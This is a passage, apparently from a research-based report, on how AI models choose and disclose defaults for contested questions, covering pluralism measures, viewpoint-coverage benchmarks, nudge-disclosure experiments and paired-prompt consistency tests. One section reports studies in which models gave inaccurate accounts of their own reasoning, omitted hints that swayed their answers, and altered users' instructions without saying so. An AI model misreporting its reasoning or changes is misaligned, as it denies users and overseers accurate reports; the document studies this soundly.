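*P*_M(*y* | *x*) = *P*_G(*y* | *x*).

To compare them, imagine that 1,000 people ask whether adult children should look after their elderly parents. In their country, 60% of people say that it is a child's duty, 30% say that the state should provide care, and 10% say that parents should arrange their own. (These figures are invented.)

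| Form of pluralism | What the 1,000 users get |
|---|---|
| Overton | Everyone gets a reply that explains all three views |
| Steerable | Each user who names a perspective gets an answer from that perspective |
| Distributional | About 600 get only the first view, 300 only the second and 100 only the third |

Steerable pluralism applies only once somebody has named a perspective, so it can't settle the default. Distributional pluralism can, but it picks each user's answer at random. About 100 users would read that parents should fend for themselves, without learning that nine in ten of their compatriots disagree. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism mainly for modelling populations, such as testing a survey before running it. Overton pluralism is the most useful of the three for someone who wants advice.

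Each form also needs its own test. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, use two measures for Overton pluralism. Coverage is the share of people's views that the reply includes. Validity is the share of the reply's views that people hold. Suppose people in a country hold three views on elderly parents, and a reply covers two of them, duty and the state, but adds one that nobody there holds. It scores two-thirds on both measures. Without validity, a model could raise its score by listing every position it could generate.

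For distributional pluralism, researchers usually compare a model with polls. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), for example, uses 2,088 survey questions, which give 28,763 pairs of country and question with known shares for each answer. One common measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps between the model's shares and the public's:

*TV* = ½ Σ |*P*_M(*y*) − *P*_G(*y*)|.

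A model that answered 70/30/0 on elderly parents would be 0.1 away from the true 60/30/10, and so would a model that answered 50/30/20, but the first would never give the view held by one person in ten. Accurate national averages can also hide errors about groups. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two equally large groups, one split 80–20 on a question and the other 20–80. A model that swapped the two groups' answers would match the national total exactly but be wrong about both groups.

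### Whether training narrowed the answers

Sorensen and colleagues suspected that training a text predictor to be an assistant reduces its distributional pluralism. They gave survey questions to models before and after that training and measured how far each model's spread of answers was from the public's, with zero meaning identical.

The assistants were nearly always further from the public than the untrained versions were. The distance from American respondents rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for one Llama 2 model, and the distance from Japanese respondents rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for Google's Gemma. The American and Japanese publics were only 0.26 apart. The one exception was GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire, and OpenAI's changes to its product range had made it hard to tell which version was the untrained one.

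Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, offered a more favourable explanation. They asked a small Llama 2 model 434 contentious yes-or-no questions, five times each, before and after assistant training, and had GPT-4 sort the replies into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most replies took one side before training, but most presented both sides afterwards, and the average reply was 11 times as long. The researchers also checked whether training had removed useful material. On 50 open-ended questions, when the original model's reply contained something that the assistant's reply lacked, a judge generally rated the original reply unhelpful. On their account, the range of views that had been spread across separate replies now appeared within each reply.

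The two findings are compatible because the tests allowed different kinds of answer. A multiple-choice survey makes a model choose one answer about elderly parents, even if it would explain all the views when writing freely. Lake's result is more relevant to a person who asks once and reads one reply. But a reply needed only two views to count as "both", and many questions have more.

### How many views a reply covers

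*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces OvertonBench, a test that draws its list of viewpoints from survey participants. About 1,200 Americans answered 60 questions, 15 of them political and 45 about everyday values, and voted on one another's statements. An algorithm grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how well replies from eight models represented their own view. A reply counted as covering a viewpoint if that group's average rating was at least 4.

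The models covered between 35% and 41% of viewpoints on average. Even a viewpoint that needed only one of the eight models to cover it had a 69% chance of being covered. The researchers also calculated what share of participants held the covered views, which can give a very different picture. These are some of the results for o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025 that did best on the political questions:

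| Topic | Viewpoints found | Viewpoints covered | Participants holding a covered view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting police funding | 17 | 12 | 61% |
| Death penalty | 9 | 6 | 46% |
| Mass deportations | 11 | 4 | 77% |
| Gun control | 6 | 2 | 66% |
| Universal basic income | 6 | 1 | 2% |

On the death penalty, the reply covered two-thirds of the viewpoints but satisfied groups that made up less than half of the participants. On deportations, it covered only about a third of the viewpoints, but those were the ones most people held. The other seven models covered none of the six viewpoints on gun control.

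It may be unreasonable to expect a perfect score. Participants approved of 85% of the statements from their own group but also 49% of those from other groups, so some of the 17 viewpoints on police funding are probably variations of the same opinion. A reply can also be useful without making every group feel well represented. But a model that satisfies none of the groups on gun control has left out opinions that differ in substance.

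Poole-Dayan and colleagues later scored three newer models on the political questions, using an AI judge to predict people's ratings. Grok-4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.19, the lowest of the 11 models tested. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides most often in the *Washington Post*'s test. The two tests used different model versions and questions, so the comparison is loose, but a reply can give two sides and still omit most of the views people hold.

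Covering more views may not make a reply look fairer. Among seven models that people had rated for political slant, those that covered more views tended to seem more slanted (the correlation between coverage and perceived neutrality was −0.41). With so few models, this could easily be chance.

Coverage also depends on what the model knows about the user. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) split the comments from about 1,200 Reddit threads into single opinions, grouped similar ones and counted how many groups a model's reply covered. Coverage fell when the prompt revealed what the user believed. An assistant with memory could therefore give regular users narrower answers than it gives new ones. A reviewer objected that the method mostly treats rare and popular opinions alike and that Reddit's users are disproportionately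 male. The researchers agreed to describe their results as specific to Reddit.

Developers can directly train a model to cover a range of views. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, had several models write from the standpoint of different communities and another model merge their drafts. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to write the combined reply. Little is known about whether such training works outside the United States. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found only four that tested Overton pluralism against real people's views, none of them country by country. A reply about elderly parents might cover the range of American opinion well but miss much of the range in Jordan.

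### Which views count as reasonable

Sorensen and colleagues propose calling an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". They suggest surveying people, grouping the answers and setting a minimum level of support. All three views on elderly parents qualify if the minimum is 5%. If it is 15%, the view that parents should arrange their own care no longer qualifies, although nobody has shown that it is less reasonable than the others.

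The "or" in the definition is also a problem because a false belief could enter the window on public support alone, for example if a third of the public holds it. Sorensen and colleagues allow developers to add further restrictions, such as for safety, and acknowledge the risk of false balance. As with equal approval, checking the facts first would be safer.

Support also has to come from some particular public. Chen and colleagues had Gemini play people from ten countries and judge whether 500 answers expressed acceptable values. No two of these characters agreed on as many as 90% of the answers, and the Arab and German ones agreed on fewer than 70%. One model's impressions of ten nationalities are weak evidence about real people, but they do suggest that a list of reasonable views acceptable in Berlin might need changes in Cairo. (Whether some basic values should hold everywhere is a separate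 dispute.)

If a developer lets the model choose which answers to list, the model could leave out one position and list another twice. *POW* (2025) found that most models seemed unable or unwilling to express positions from the authoritarian left or the liberal right. In *PERSPECTRA* (2026), models overestimated the number of distinct viewpoints in a text.

Listing a view twice gives its side more room, much as a separate paragraph for the Falkland Islanders would. If a reply on elderly parents treats religious duty and gratitude as separate views, the case for family care fills two of four paragraphs instead of one of three. Wu and Bodhwani make the same point about systems that combine several models with equal weight.

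Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each view has. That would help with elderly parents, since a reader who sees "60%, 30% and 10%" won't assume that three paragraphs represent three equally popular views. But the figures must be accurate, and the models that Mundada and colleagues tested were poor at ranking opinions by popularity. Survey estimates from newer models still tend to be some years out of date, so an assistant with web access should look up a poll instead.

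Sorensen and colleagues also concede that pluralism may never be completely neutral, but argue that it can still be fairer than picking one answer. That seems right when the alternative is to hide two of the three views on elderly parents. Someone who disagrees with the list can see which views it includes and ask about any missing view they know of.

### Long replies, spoken replies and single actions

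Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that Overton pluralism needs long replies. At 40 words per viewpoint, a reply on police funding that covered all 17 viewpoints would take 680 words. An assistant can shorten the reply by describing the main divisions and offering to describe the rest, but it then has to decide which views are the main ones.

Length is an even bigger problem for a voice assistant. At 150 words a minute, those 680 words would take four and a half minutes to read aloud, and a listener can't skim ahead or glance back. Someone who asks a kitchen speaker about elderly parents may walk away after the first view. The speaker could instead name all three views in one sentence and then ask which to explain. This would keep the initial answer short, though the user would still hear one view first.

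The first position is an advantage on a screen too, because a user in a hurry may copy whichever translation is on top. Google orders its two translations alphabetically by label, so "feminine" always comes before "masculine" in English, even though the rule doesn't refer to gender. With the German labels *männlich* and *weiblich*, the same rule would put the masculine first.

Some tasks allow only one result. An assistant sending an email has to choose "he", "she" or "they", and one that books a care home for someone's parent can't also leave the parent with the family. Models that write balanced essays don't necessarily stay balanced when they have to decide. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) compared models in different roles on questions without a consensus. The models gave balanced answers as writers and argued for either side as debaters, but took definite positions as judges, even on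 whether to watch sport on television. An operator who tests only a model's essays could miss the defaults it follows when it acts.

When several people share one decision, Sorensen and colleagues suggest scoring each option for each person and combining the scores with an explicit formula. For *n* people with scores *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, the combined score is

*w* = ((1/*n*) Σ *u*ᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)).

With α = 0, *w* is the ordinary average. Higher values of α give more weight to whoever is least satisfied. At α = 1, the formula is undefined, so the geometric mean replaces it.

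Suppose ten colleagues use one assistant to book lunch. Six score a steakhouse 9 and a vegetarian café 6, three score them 8 and 7, and one, a vegetarian, scores them 1 and 9. The steakhouse has the higher average, 7.9 against 6.6, and it still wins at α = 1. At α = 2 the café wins, 6.5 against 4.9. The formula makes the tradeoff visible, but somebody has to choose α, and the colleagues may disagree about that too.

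Asking the user is often simpler than giving several answers. The assistant can show a draft email with the pronoun highlighted, or ask who is vegetarian before it books a table. If nobody is available to answer, it needs a single default, preferably one that is easy to undo.

### When several answers beat one

Several answers are worth giving when the extra versions are more likely to help the reader than to waste their time. Let *p* be the chance that a single default suits the user, and *q* the chance that a list of *k* versions contains one that does. If *L* is the harm from an unsuitable answer and *r* the nuisance of reading one more version, the list is better when

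(*q* − *p*) × *L* > (*k* − 1) × *r*.

For the Turkish doctor, suppose a guess is right half the time, the pair contains the right version 95% of the time, and a wrong pronoun is ten times as bad as reading an extra sentence. The left side is 4.5*r* and the right side is *r*, so showing both is clearly better. For the passage with five people, the left side can't exceed 10*r*, but the right side is 31*r* because the user has to read 31 extra versions, so a single translation with a note about the pronouns would be better. These numbers are invented too, and the rule assumes that the user can recognise the right version.

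Listing both also works well for the question about litres in a gallon, because the American and British figures fit in one line. It works poorly for the employment contract, because each country's law would need its own analysis and the user can say where they work. On questions of value, the rule underestimates the benefit of a list. A woman deciding whether to move in with her father may learn something from the two views she doesn't hold.

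The gain from a list depends on *q*, which depends on who drew up the list. Wu and Bodhwani point out that adjusting the weights of the answers in a system can't add a missing one. For example, if the Turkish doctor goes by "they", neither of Google's two translations is right, however clearly Google labels them.

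## Telling users which default was used

When Google Translate gives both a feminine and a masculine translation of a Turkish sentence, the labels show that the original didn't specify gender. Users usually can't tell that from a single answer. Disclosure means telling users which default the assistant applied, why, and how to change it.

### Four places to disclose a default

A developer can put this information in the reply itself, provide it when the user asks, show it in the settings or publish it in a document. Suppose an assistant's default for disputed places is to use the commonest name in the language of the conversation. For a question in Spanish about the Falklands, the four disclosures might read like this:

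| Place | Example | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| In the reply | "I've used 'Malvinas', the usual name in Spanish. I can use 'Falkland' if you prefer." | Everyone who reads the reply |
| On request | "You wrote in Spanish and hadn't chosen a name, so I used the commonest Spanish one. Tell me if you'd like another." | Users who suspect there was a choice and ask about it |
| In the settings | "Disputed place names: commonest in my language (default), official in my country, or both" | Users who open that menu |
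| In a published document | "If a place has rival names, the assistant uses the commonest one in the language of the conversation, unless the user or operator asks for another." | Mostly journalists, researchers and operators |

Only the first reaches a person who doesn't know that the islands have two names. If users of Microsoft Word are any guide, few people would see the menu, and people who reach the model through another company's product may not have one. The document states a rule but doesn't show what happened in a particular reply. It can also change without most people noticing. OpenAI warned in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that it would not write a blog post about every update.

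The developer's staff write the settings and the document, so they can check the wording. The model writes the other two, which will be accurate only if it can identify what it did and why.

### Consent, correction and accountability

The argument from consent is that people can't accept a choice they don't know somebody made for them. The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that defaults "typically work best in the dark", and a default that has to stay hidden looks a lot like manipulation. According to a 2011 House of Lords report, telling people directly is preferable, but it is acceptable if a perceptive person could work out that someone was steering them. A pre-ticked box meets that weaker standard, but "Malvinas" in a Spanish sentence doesn't, because even a perceptive reader has no reason to question it. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* treats the visibility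 of a decision and the disclosure of its intent as separate features of a default, and an assistant's defaults often lack both.

Telling users which default was used lets them correct it, which is useful even when nobody is being manipulated. A user in Mumbai who reads "Under California law" can fix the mistake in a few words. *Rethinking Nudge* (Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, 2020) says that scholars who design default rules have usually focused on how hard it is to opt out, while its own theory focuses on how hard it is to become informed. The focus on information suits assistants, because users can easily correct a choice once they know about it. A good notice tells them what the assistant assumed and what the alternative would be.

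Accountability mostly depends on the company publishing how it intends the assistant to behave. OpenAI argues that this lets outsiders distinguish faults from deliberate choices. If the published guidelines require the assistant to present both Britain's and Argentina's claims to the Falkland Islands (Malvinas), and a reply gives only Argentina's, a journalist can report a fault. Without published guidelines, the company could say it had intended that reply.

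Consent and correction are more valuable if people can resist a default once they know about it. Psychologists and economists have tested whether they can, in experiments with forms, donations and hot chocolate.

### Do people who know about a default still follow it?

In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) asked Carnegie Mellon alumni and *New York Times* readers to fill in an imaginary advance directive, a form that records which treatments a person wants when they are too ill to speak. For five treatments, such as dialysis and a feeding tube, the form came with an answer already selected. For some people, that answer was to accept the treatment to prolong life, and for others it was to refuse it for the sake of comfort. Half learned about the defaults before they chose and half afterwards. Everyone then filled in the form again with nothing selected.

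| When people learned of the default | Chose comfort, comfort default | Chose comfort, prolong default | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only after choosing | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| Before choosing | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| After choosing, then chose again | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

The paper's conclusion that defaults survive disclosure is correct, but it understates how much disclosure weakened them. The gap between people given opposite defaults was about two-fifths smaller among those who knew about the default in advance. The notice also explained that other participants had received the opposite default, so nobody could read the selected answer as advice, whereas an assistant that discloses a default would usually still seem to recommend it.

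In the same study, defaults had no effect on a more general question, whether participants would rather live as long as possible or avoid suffering. More than three-quarters chose to avoid suffering, whichever form they received. The participants were well educated and their choices were hypothetical, and on this question most seem to have known what they wanted.

Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016), in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, tested a stronger notice that explained how the default was meant to affect people. In one experiment, they gave away hot chocolate at a university. With a sign explaining the default, 90% of people took whipped cream when it came automatically and 2% when they had to ask for it. Without the sign, the figures were 100% and 6%. Across four other experiments pooled together, the default effect was 1.29 standard deviations with disclosure and 1.16 without, a difference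 that chance could easily explain.

Participants had noticed the disclosure, though. In two experiments, they imagined renting a flat from a landlord who offered up to 14 upgrades. Those who learned in advance how the landlord's default would affect them rated it as fairer than those who learned nothing (5.58 against 5.25 on a seven-point scale). They were also more willing to deal with the landlord again if they learned this before choosing rather than afterwards (4.71 against 3.95). When the upgrades were luxuries, disclosure led people to choose fewer of them, and the drop was about the same whether or not the upgrades were included by default. Disclosure had made people warier of the upgrades, but the default still influenced their choices.

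Steffel and colleagues' explanation is that a default prompts people to look first for reasons to keep it, and that knowing this doesn't tell them how to stop. Making people wait for at least a minute didn't help, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier evidence that defaults weaken when people have more time. But asking them to write down why they might prefer the standard or the upgraded version of each item cut the gap between the two defaults from 4.4 upgrades to 2.4.

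Real money makes little difference to the pattern. Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018), in *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?*, gave students in Rotterdam €10 each and asked how much they would put towards retiring carbon permits. Most saw a button suggesting €8, with or without a notice. Bruns and colleagues' working paper reports these results:

| What students saw | Average contribution | Gave exactly €8 |
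|---|---|---|
| No default | €1.67 | 0% |
| Default, no notice | €3.24 | 20% |
| Default, with a notice that it might influence them | €2.49 | 7% |
| Default, with a notice of its purpose | €2.92 | 15% |
| Default, with both notices | €2.85 | 17% |

None of the notices made a statistically significant difference, and the published article concludes that defaults can be transparent and still work. But each group had only about 40 students, so the experiment could have missed a large effect. A rough calculation from the averages puts the effect of the first notice between a gain of 50 cents and a loss of €2, which is more than the €1.57 the default had added.

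Michaelsen (2024) reviews the research in *Transparency and nudging* and finds that most results are consistent with these three papers. One exception is an experiment by Gråd and colleagues, in which disclosure cut the share of people who gave part of a small bonus to charity from 62% to 50%. In other exceptions, at least one version of the notice made people follow the default more, perhaps because the notice worked as a second nudge.

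Michaelsen also found a weakness in much of this work: many participants didn't take in the disclosure, so it could hardly change their behaviour. In several studies, only about half the participants or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about the notice they had just read. In one pair of experiments, about a third of people noticed a preselected option without help, and almost 60% noticed it when a notice pointed it out.

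### Informing people and changing what they do

A notice can inform people even if it changes no choices on average. That may be enough for consent, since a tenant who knows about the landlord's tactic and keeps the upgrades has at least had the chance to object. If the notice is also meant to help people correct an unsuitable default, some people need to act on it, but only those whom the default doesn't suit.

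Correction should also work better for an assistant than the experiments suggest. Participants could already see which box was ticked, so the notice told them only about the default's influence. A user who asks about a contract can't see that the assistant assumed California law. If the assistant discloses that assumption, a user in Mumbai can recognize that it's wrong without having to overcome a bias.

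The experiments are a better guide to defaults that work by emphasis. Suppose an assistant adds, "I have put Britain's claim first, which may influence you." The reader knows about the order but has still read Britain's claim first, and has no obvious way to correct for that. Warnings did more in the search experiments described earlier, where they weakened the effect of a biased ranking but didn't remove it. People learned from those warnings that the ranking was slanted, which is a reason to distrust it.

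Research on chatbots has found a similar effect. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher, Feng and colleagues had about 300 American Democrats and Republicans talk to a liberal, conservative or unbiased model while forming opinions on unfamiliar political topics and dividing up a city budget. Participants moved towards a biased model's side even when it was the opposite of their own. Those who knew more about AI moved somewhat less, though the relationship was weak. The researchers did not tell participants about the slant, so the experiment shows why somemight want a label but not whether one would work.

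*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested authorship labels on 1,601 Americans, who each saw a message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. An AI model wrote every message, but some were labeled as written by an AI expert, some as written by a human expert, and some had no label. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much their opinions moved, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they would share it.

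That disclosure clearly informed people without changing what they did. Their response was reasonable, because knowing that a machine wrote an argument doesn't show that the argument is wrong. A label about slant gives readers more useful information. Readers who see "This reply covers only the case for paying athletes" know to look for the case against, which the assistant can offer to supply.

### What notices cost

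Every notice lengthens the reply. A reply to the short Spanish question about the Falklands involves at least six defaults, including its language and how much space it gives each side. If the assistant disclosed six of them in 15 words each, the user would have 90 extra words to read.

People also stop reading notices they see all the time. *Designing Consent*, a field experiment with cookie banners, found that many users dismissed the banner without making a choice. It also compared asking people on each website with asking once for the whole browser. An assistant could similarly let users choose a rule for place names once, or show a notice only the first time a default applies, much as United Nations maps rely on one standard note.

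A less obvious risk is that disclosure falsely reassures users. Steffel's participants thought better of a landlord who explained the default, even one who openly wanted a tax break, but the default still influenced them. A developer could likewise gain trust by having the assistant say "I aim to present all sides fairly" while its replies stayed as slanted as before. A notice should therefore name the choice the assistant made, such as "I have put the government's case first", so that a reader can check it.

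Disclosure can also make the person who discloses behave worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had advisers help other people guess the value of coins in a jar. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they inflated their advice further, and the guessers did not discount it enough to compensate. One explanation is moral licensing, in which advisers feel freer to exaggerate once they have given a warning. Steffel and colleagues, citing later work by the same three researchers, note that people may have nothing to compare a disclosed conflict with and so may not understand what it means, which could help explain why the guessers discounted too little.

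Disclosing a slant might make the people who build an assistant feel licensed to leave it in place, though the model itself probably feels no such license. Once a company has labelled its assistant's replies as leaning left on immigration, the team responsible has less reason to fix them. This is speculation, because the experiment involved individual advisers who were paid to mislead, but the risk is still a good reason for developers to keep working on a slant after they disclose it.

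### Can a model report its own defaults?

If a user asks, "Why did you say 'Malvinas'?", the accuracy of the assistant's answer depends largely on where the default came from. If an operator's instructions require that name, the assistant can read and report them, unless the operator has told it to keep them private. If the name comes from training, the assistant has no text to look up, so its explanation may be plausible but wrong.

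*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model instead described the textbook method of carrying the one.

Models also fail to mention information that evidently influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are old now, but two 2026 studies discussed earlier found similar omissions in newer ones. The models in AlShikh's study altered business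 instructions without telling the user, and the models that translated a recipe for an "opponent" didn't mention that they had made a political guess.

Some of the evidence is encouraging. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Morris and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to the question of defaults. The researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make choices, for example between flats, according to random weights for features such as natural light and quiet. The models could report these weights fairly accurately, even though the training never stated them. Further training in describing themselves made the models more accurate, including on preferences that this training had not covered. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) planted concepts directly in a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus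 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

So a model may have some real access to its own preferences, but not enough for users to rely on its word. Political defaults are particularly hard to report because the model may have no single position to describe. Amayuelas and colleagues found that the political position of a model's "neutral" text varies with the language and with small changes in wording. If someone asks the assistant where it stands on immigration, "in the middle" could be true for only some phrasings.

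Where possible, it is safer for the product's software to explain the default than for the model to do so. The software can record whether it gave the model the user's location, a stored memory or an operator's instruction, and could list those items beside the reply. The list would show what information the model had, but not how much each item affected the reply. The developer can measure habits that come from training by checking many replies, and publish figures for the model to quote. An assistant that has no such record should say that it doesn't know why it chose a name, because an invented reason would be less useful, even if it were more satisfying.

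### When a notice is worth the interruption

A simple rule can help to decide which defaults deserve a notice inside the reply. It is only an illustration, and nobody has tested it. Let *p* be the chance that the user would want a different default, *L* the cost to them of getting the wrong one and *c* the cost of the interruption. The assistant should disclose when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

The rule is like the earlier one for asking a question, but *c* is smaller because the user can read a notice and carry on. A 15-word notice takes about four seconds to read, so seconds are a convenient unit. The other numbers in these two cases are made up.

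In the first case, someone asks in Spanish what the climate of the islands is like, and the assistant writes "Malvinas". Perhaps 3% of people who ask this in Spanish would prefer "Falkland", and the wrong name bothers them as much as losing 30 seconds would. The expected loss is 0.03 × 30 = 0.9 seconds, which is less than four seconds, so the assistant should answer without mentioning the choice of name.

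In the second case, a travel agent in Madrid asks for an email in Spanish to a guesthouse in Stanley. Many islanders dislike the name "Malvinas", so there may be a 60% chance that the agent would want to avoid it. Repairing the relationship might take ten minutes. The expected loss is then 0.6 × 600 = 360 seconds, 90 times the time the notice takes. The assistant should use the same default as before, but disclose it in a line above the draft. OpenAI's instruction that a model should state its assumption or ask when a mistake would be serious supports this.

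The simple version assumes that the notice works. If *a* is the chance that the user takes it in and can act on it, the test becomes *a* × *p* × *L* > *c*. Michaelsen's review suggests that *a* may be a half or less. The email still passes easily, at 180 seconds. For the order of arguments, *a* could be much lower, because people who know about an order effect may not be able to undo it. A notice may then not be worth including even if the tilt is serious, and the developer would do better to alternate the order.

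The rule also relies on what a user would want, which is a weakness because someone who has only heard one side's account of the islands may not want the other. It doesn't add up small effects across people either, so a slant that barely affects each reader could fail the test every time and still shift opinion across a country. A published document handles these widespread small effects better, because it interrupts nobody and can benefit everyone even if only a few people read it. A developer can therefore publish every default it knows about and keep notices in replies for the few that pass the test.

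### What OpenAI promises about local versions

Governments increasingly ask for assistants adapted to their own country, which creates new defaults for users to know about. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) allows a local version to use a different language or tone, but requires the facts it gives and the balance between them to stay the same. Some limits apply in every country, including a ban on using the models for persecution or mass surveillance.

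OpenAI also promises that if the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT will state in each affected reply what type of information it removed and why, without revealing the information itself. It will also identify anything added. Suppose a country banned any account of a neighbour's claim to a disputed island. ChatGPT would tell users there that it had left out material about a rival claim because of that law. They wouldn't get the argument, but they would know that one exists and could look for it elsewhere. The decision rule clearly favours disclosure here, because a hidden legal omission is harmful and the notice is short.

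The promise covers only products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. The October 2025 Model Spec says that OpenAI encourages operators, and organisations that buy ChatGPT subscriptions, to follow the same principles but does not require them to. The one pilot that the February post describes is a version of ChatGPT Edu for students in Estonia, adapted to the local curriculum. That looks like an organisation's subscription, so the students may have less protection than someone using ordinary ChatGPT.

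Language and substance are also hard to separate. Amayuelas and colleagues found that the language of a request shifts supposedly neutral text on democracy or immigration, so a version that changes only the language can unintentionally change the balance too. OpenAI makes a related commitment with the same limit. It says it will never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, but this doesn't cover whatever the model picked up in training.

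Unintended slants of this kind may matter more than deliberate ones. The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up to review its content decisions, tested widely used models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) reports that some were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. It warns that users may be experiencing censorship by proxy with little indication of it. *An Export We Don't Want*, also by the Board, asks companies to disclose when legal restrictions or government pressure have probably influenced a model's output.

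OpenAI's promise is not enough to meet that request. A company that removes a paragraph to comply with a law knows it has done so and can attach a notice. But if a model criticises a government less because its training text did, no paragraph has been removed, and the company may learn of the difference only when somebody compares the replies.

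## Testing whether default choices are consistent

Comparing replies is often the only way to find a default that nobody wrote down and that the model can't describe. In a paired-prompt test, a tester sends a model two requests that differ only in side, language, name or order. For example, the tester might ask for a speech supporting Britain's claim to the Falklands and, in a separate conversation, one supporting Argentina's, then check whether the two are equally good.

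### What counts as consistent

An assistant is consistent if one stated rule accounts for its replies to related prompts. The rule specifies which facts about a request matter. When those facts change, a consistent assistant changes its reply as the rule requires, and otherwise it keeps the reply the same.

To make this exact, let *x* be a prompt, *x*′ a changed version of it, and *m* the feature of the reply that the tester measures. For a speech, *m* might run from −1 (entirely for Argentina) to +1 (entirely for Britain). What counts as consistent depends on the change:

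- After a rewording, the measure should stay the same: *m*(*x*′) = *m*(*x*).
- After a swap of sides, it should change to match: *m*(*x*′) = −*m*(*x*).
- After a change in a relevant fact *c*, such as the country, it may differ, but both replies should follow the same rule *r*: *m*(*x*) = *r*(*c*) and *m*(*x*′) = *r*(*c*′).

| What changes | Example | Consistent result |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Who governs the Falklands?" becomes "Which country runs the Falklands?" | The same answer |
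| Order | "Britain or Argentina?" becomes "Argentina or Britain?" | The same answer |
| Name | "Falklands" becomes "Malvinas" in an English question | The same facts, though the reply may copy the user's word |
| Side | A speech for Britain becomes one for Argentina | The opposite conclusion, argued equally well |
| Language | English becomes Spanish | The same facts and balance, perhaps with a different name |
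| Country | A contract in California becomes one in Florida | A different answer, because the law differs |

Testers have to decide in advance whether the answer to each question should vary by location. A test that required the same answer everywhere would penalize an assistant for correctly giving a Californian and a Floridian different answers about the same contract. But if the test allowed any difference between countries, an assistant could pass while telling Argentines that the Falkland Islands (Malvinas) are rightfully Argentine and Britons that they are rightfully British.

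A single pair can also need two expectations. When the language changes, the answer can use a different name for the islands, but it must still name the same government as running them. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) makes a similar distinction, allowing a model to mirror a user's tone but not to let the user's politics affect its reasoning, coverage or facts.

### A small test, step by step

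Suppose a developer has published a rule for disputed places. Names follow local usage, so the assistant writes the commonest name in the language of the conversation. Law follows global usage, so the assistant describes a territory's legal status as international courts and UN bodies do, whatever the language. The developer could test this as follows:

1. Choose the disputes before seeing any replies. Here there are 40 places, each with two claimants who speak different languages.
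2. Write the pairs. For each place, one pair of prompts asks for a short description, to see which name the assistant uses, and another asks about legal status. Each pair puts the same question in both claimants' languages, and a fluent speaker checks that the two versions mean the same thing.
3. Send every prompt in a new conversation with memory off. Send some prompts twice without changing them, to see how much replies vary by chance.
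4. Score the replies. Software can find the name. For legal status, translate all the replies into one language first, so that the people scoring them can't tell which language the question was in.
5. Sort the pairs. A pair is "local" if each reply follows the usage or legal position of its own language's side, "global" if both replies follow international usage, and "neither" otherwise.

These are invented results:

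| Type of choice | Local | Global | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 37 | 1 | 2 |
| Law | 2 | 36 | 2 |

The consistency rate is the share of pairs that follow the rule, which is 37 out of 40 (92.5%) for names and 36 out of 40 (90%) for law. With so few pairs, each rate needs a margin of error. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for shares close to 100%. For a rate *p* from *n* pairs, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between

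(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

The ranges for names (80% to 97%) and law (77% to 96%) overlap almost entirely, so the developer can't conclude that the assistant handles names better. If two of 40 unchanged repeats also produced different names, chance could explain most of the three misses.

Five runs of the 40 name pairs produce 200 results, but if the model nearly always treats a given dispute the same way, the repeat runs add little information. If runs on the same dispute have a correlation of *ρ*, then *k* runs on each of *n* disputes give as much information as one run on each of *nk*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent disputes. If *ρ* is 0.8, the 200 results are equivalent to about 48 independent ones, so adding disputes would help more than repeating runs.

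The assistant is consistent within each type of choice, but it follows different principles for names and law. A tester who demanded one principle for both would reach a very different verdict:

| Rule the tester applies | Pairs that follow it |
|---|---|
| Local usage for everything | 39 of 80 (49%) |
| Global usage for everything | 37 of 80 (46%) |
| Local names, global law | 73 of 80 (91%) |

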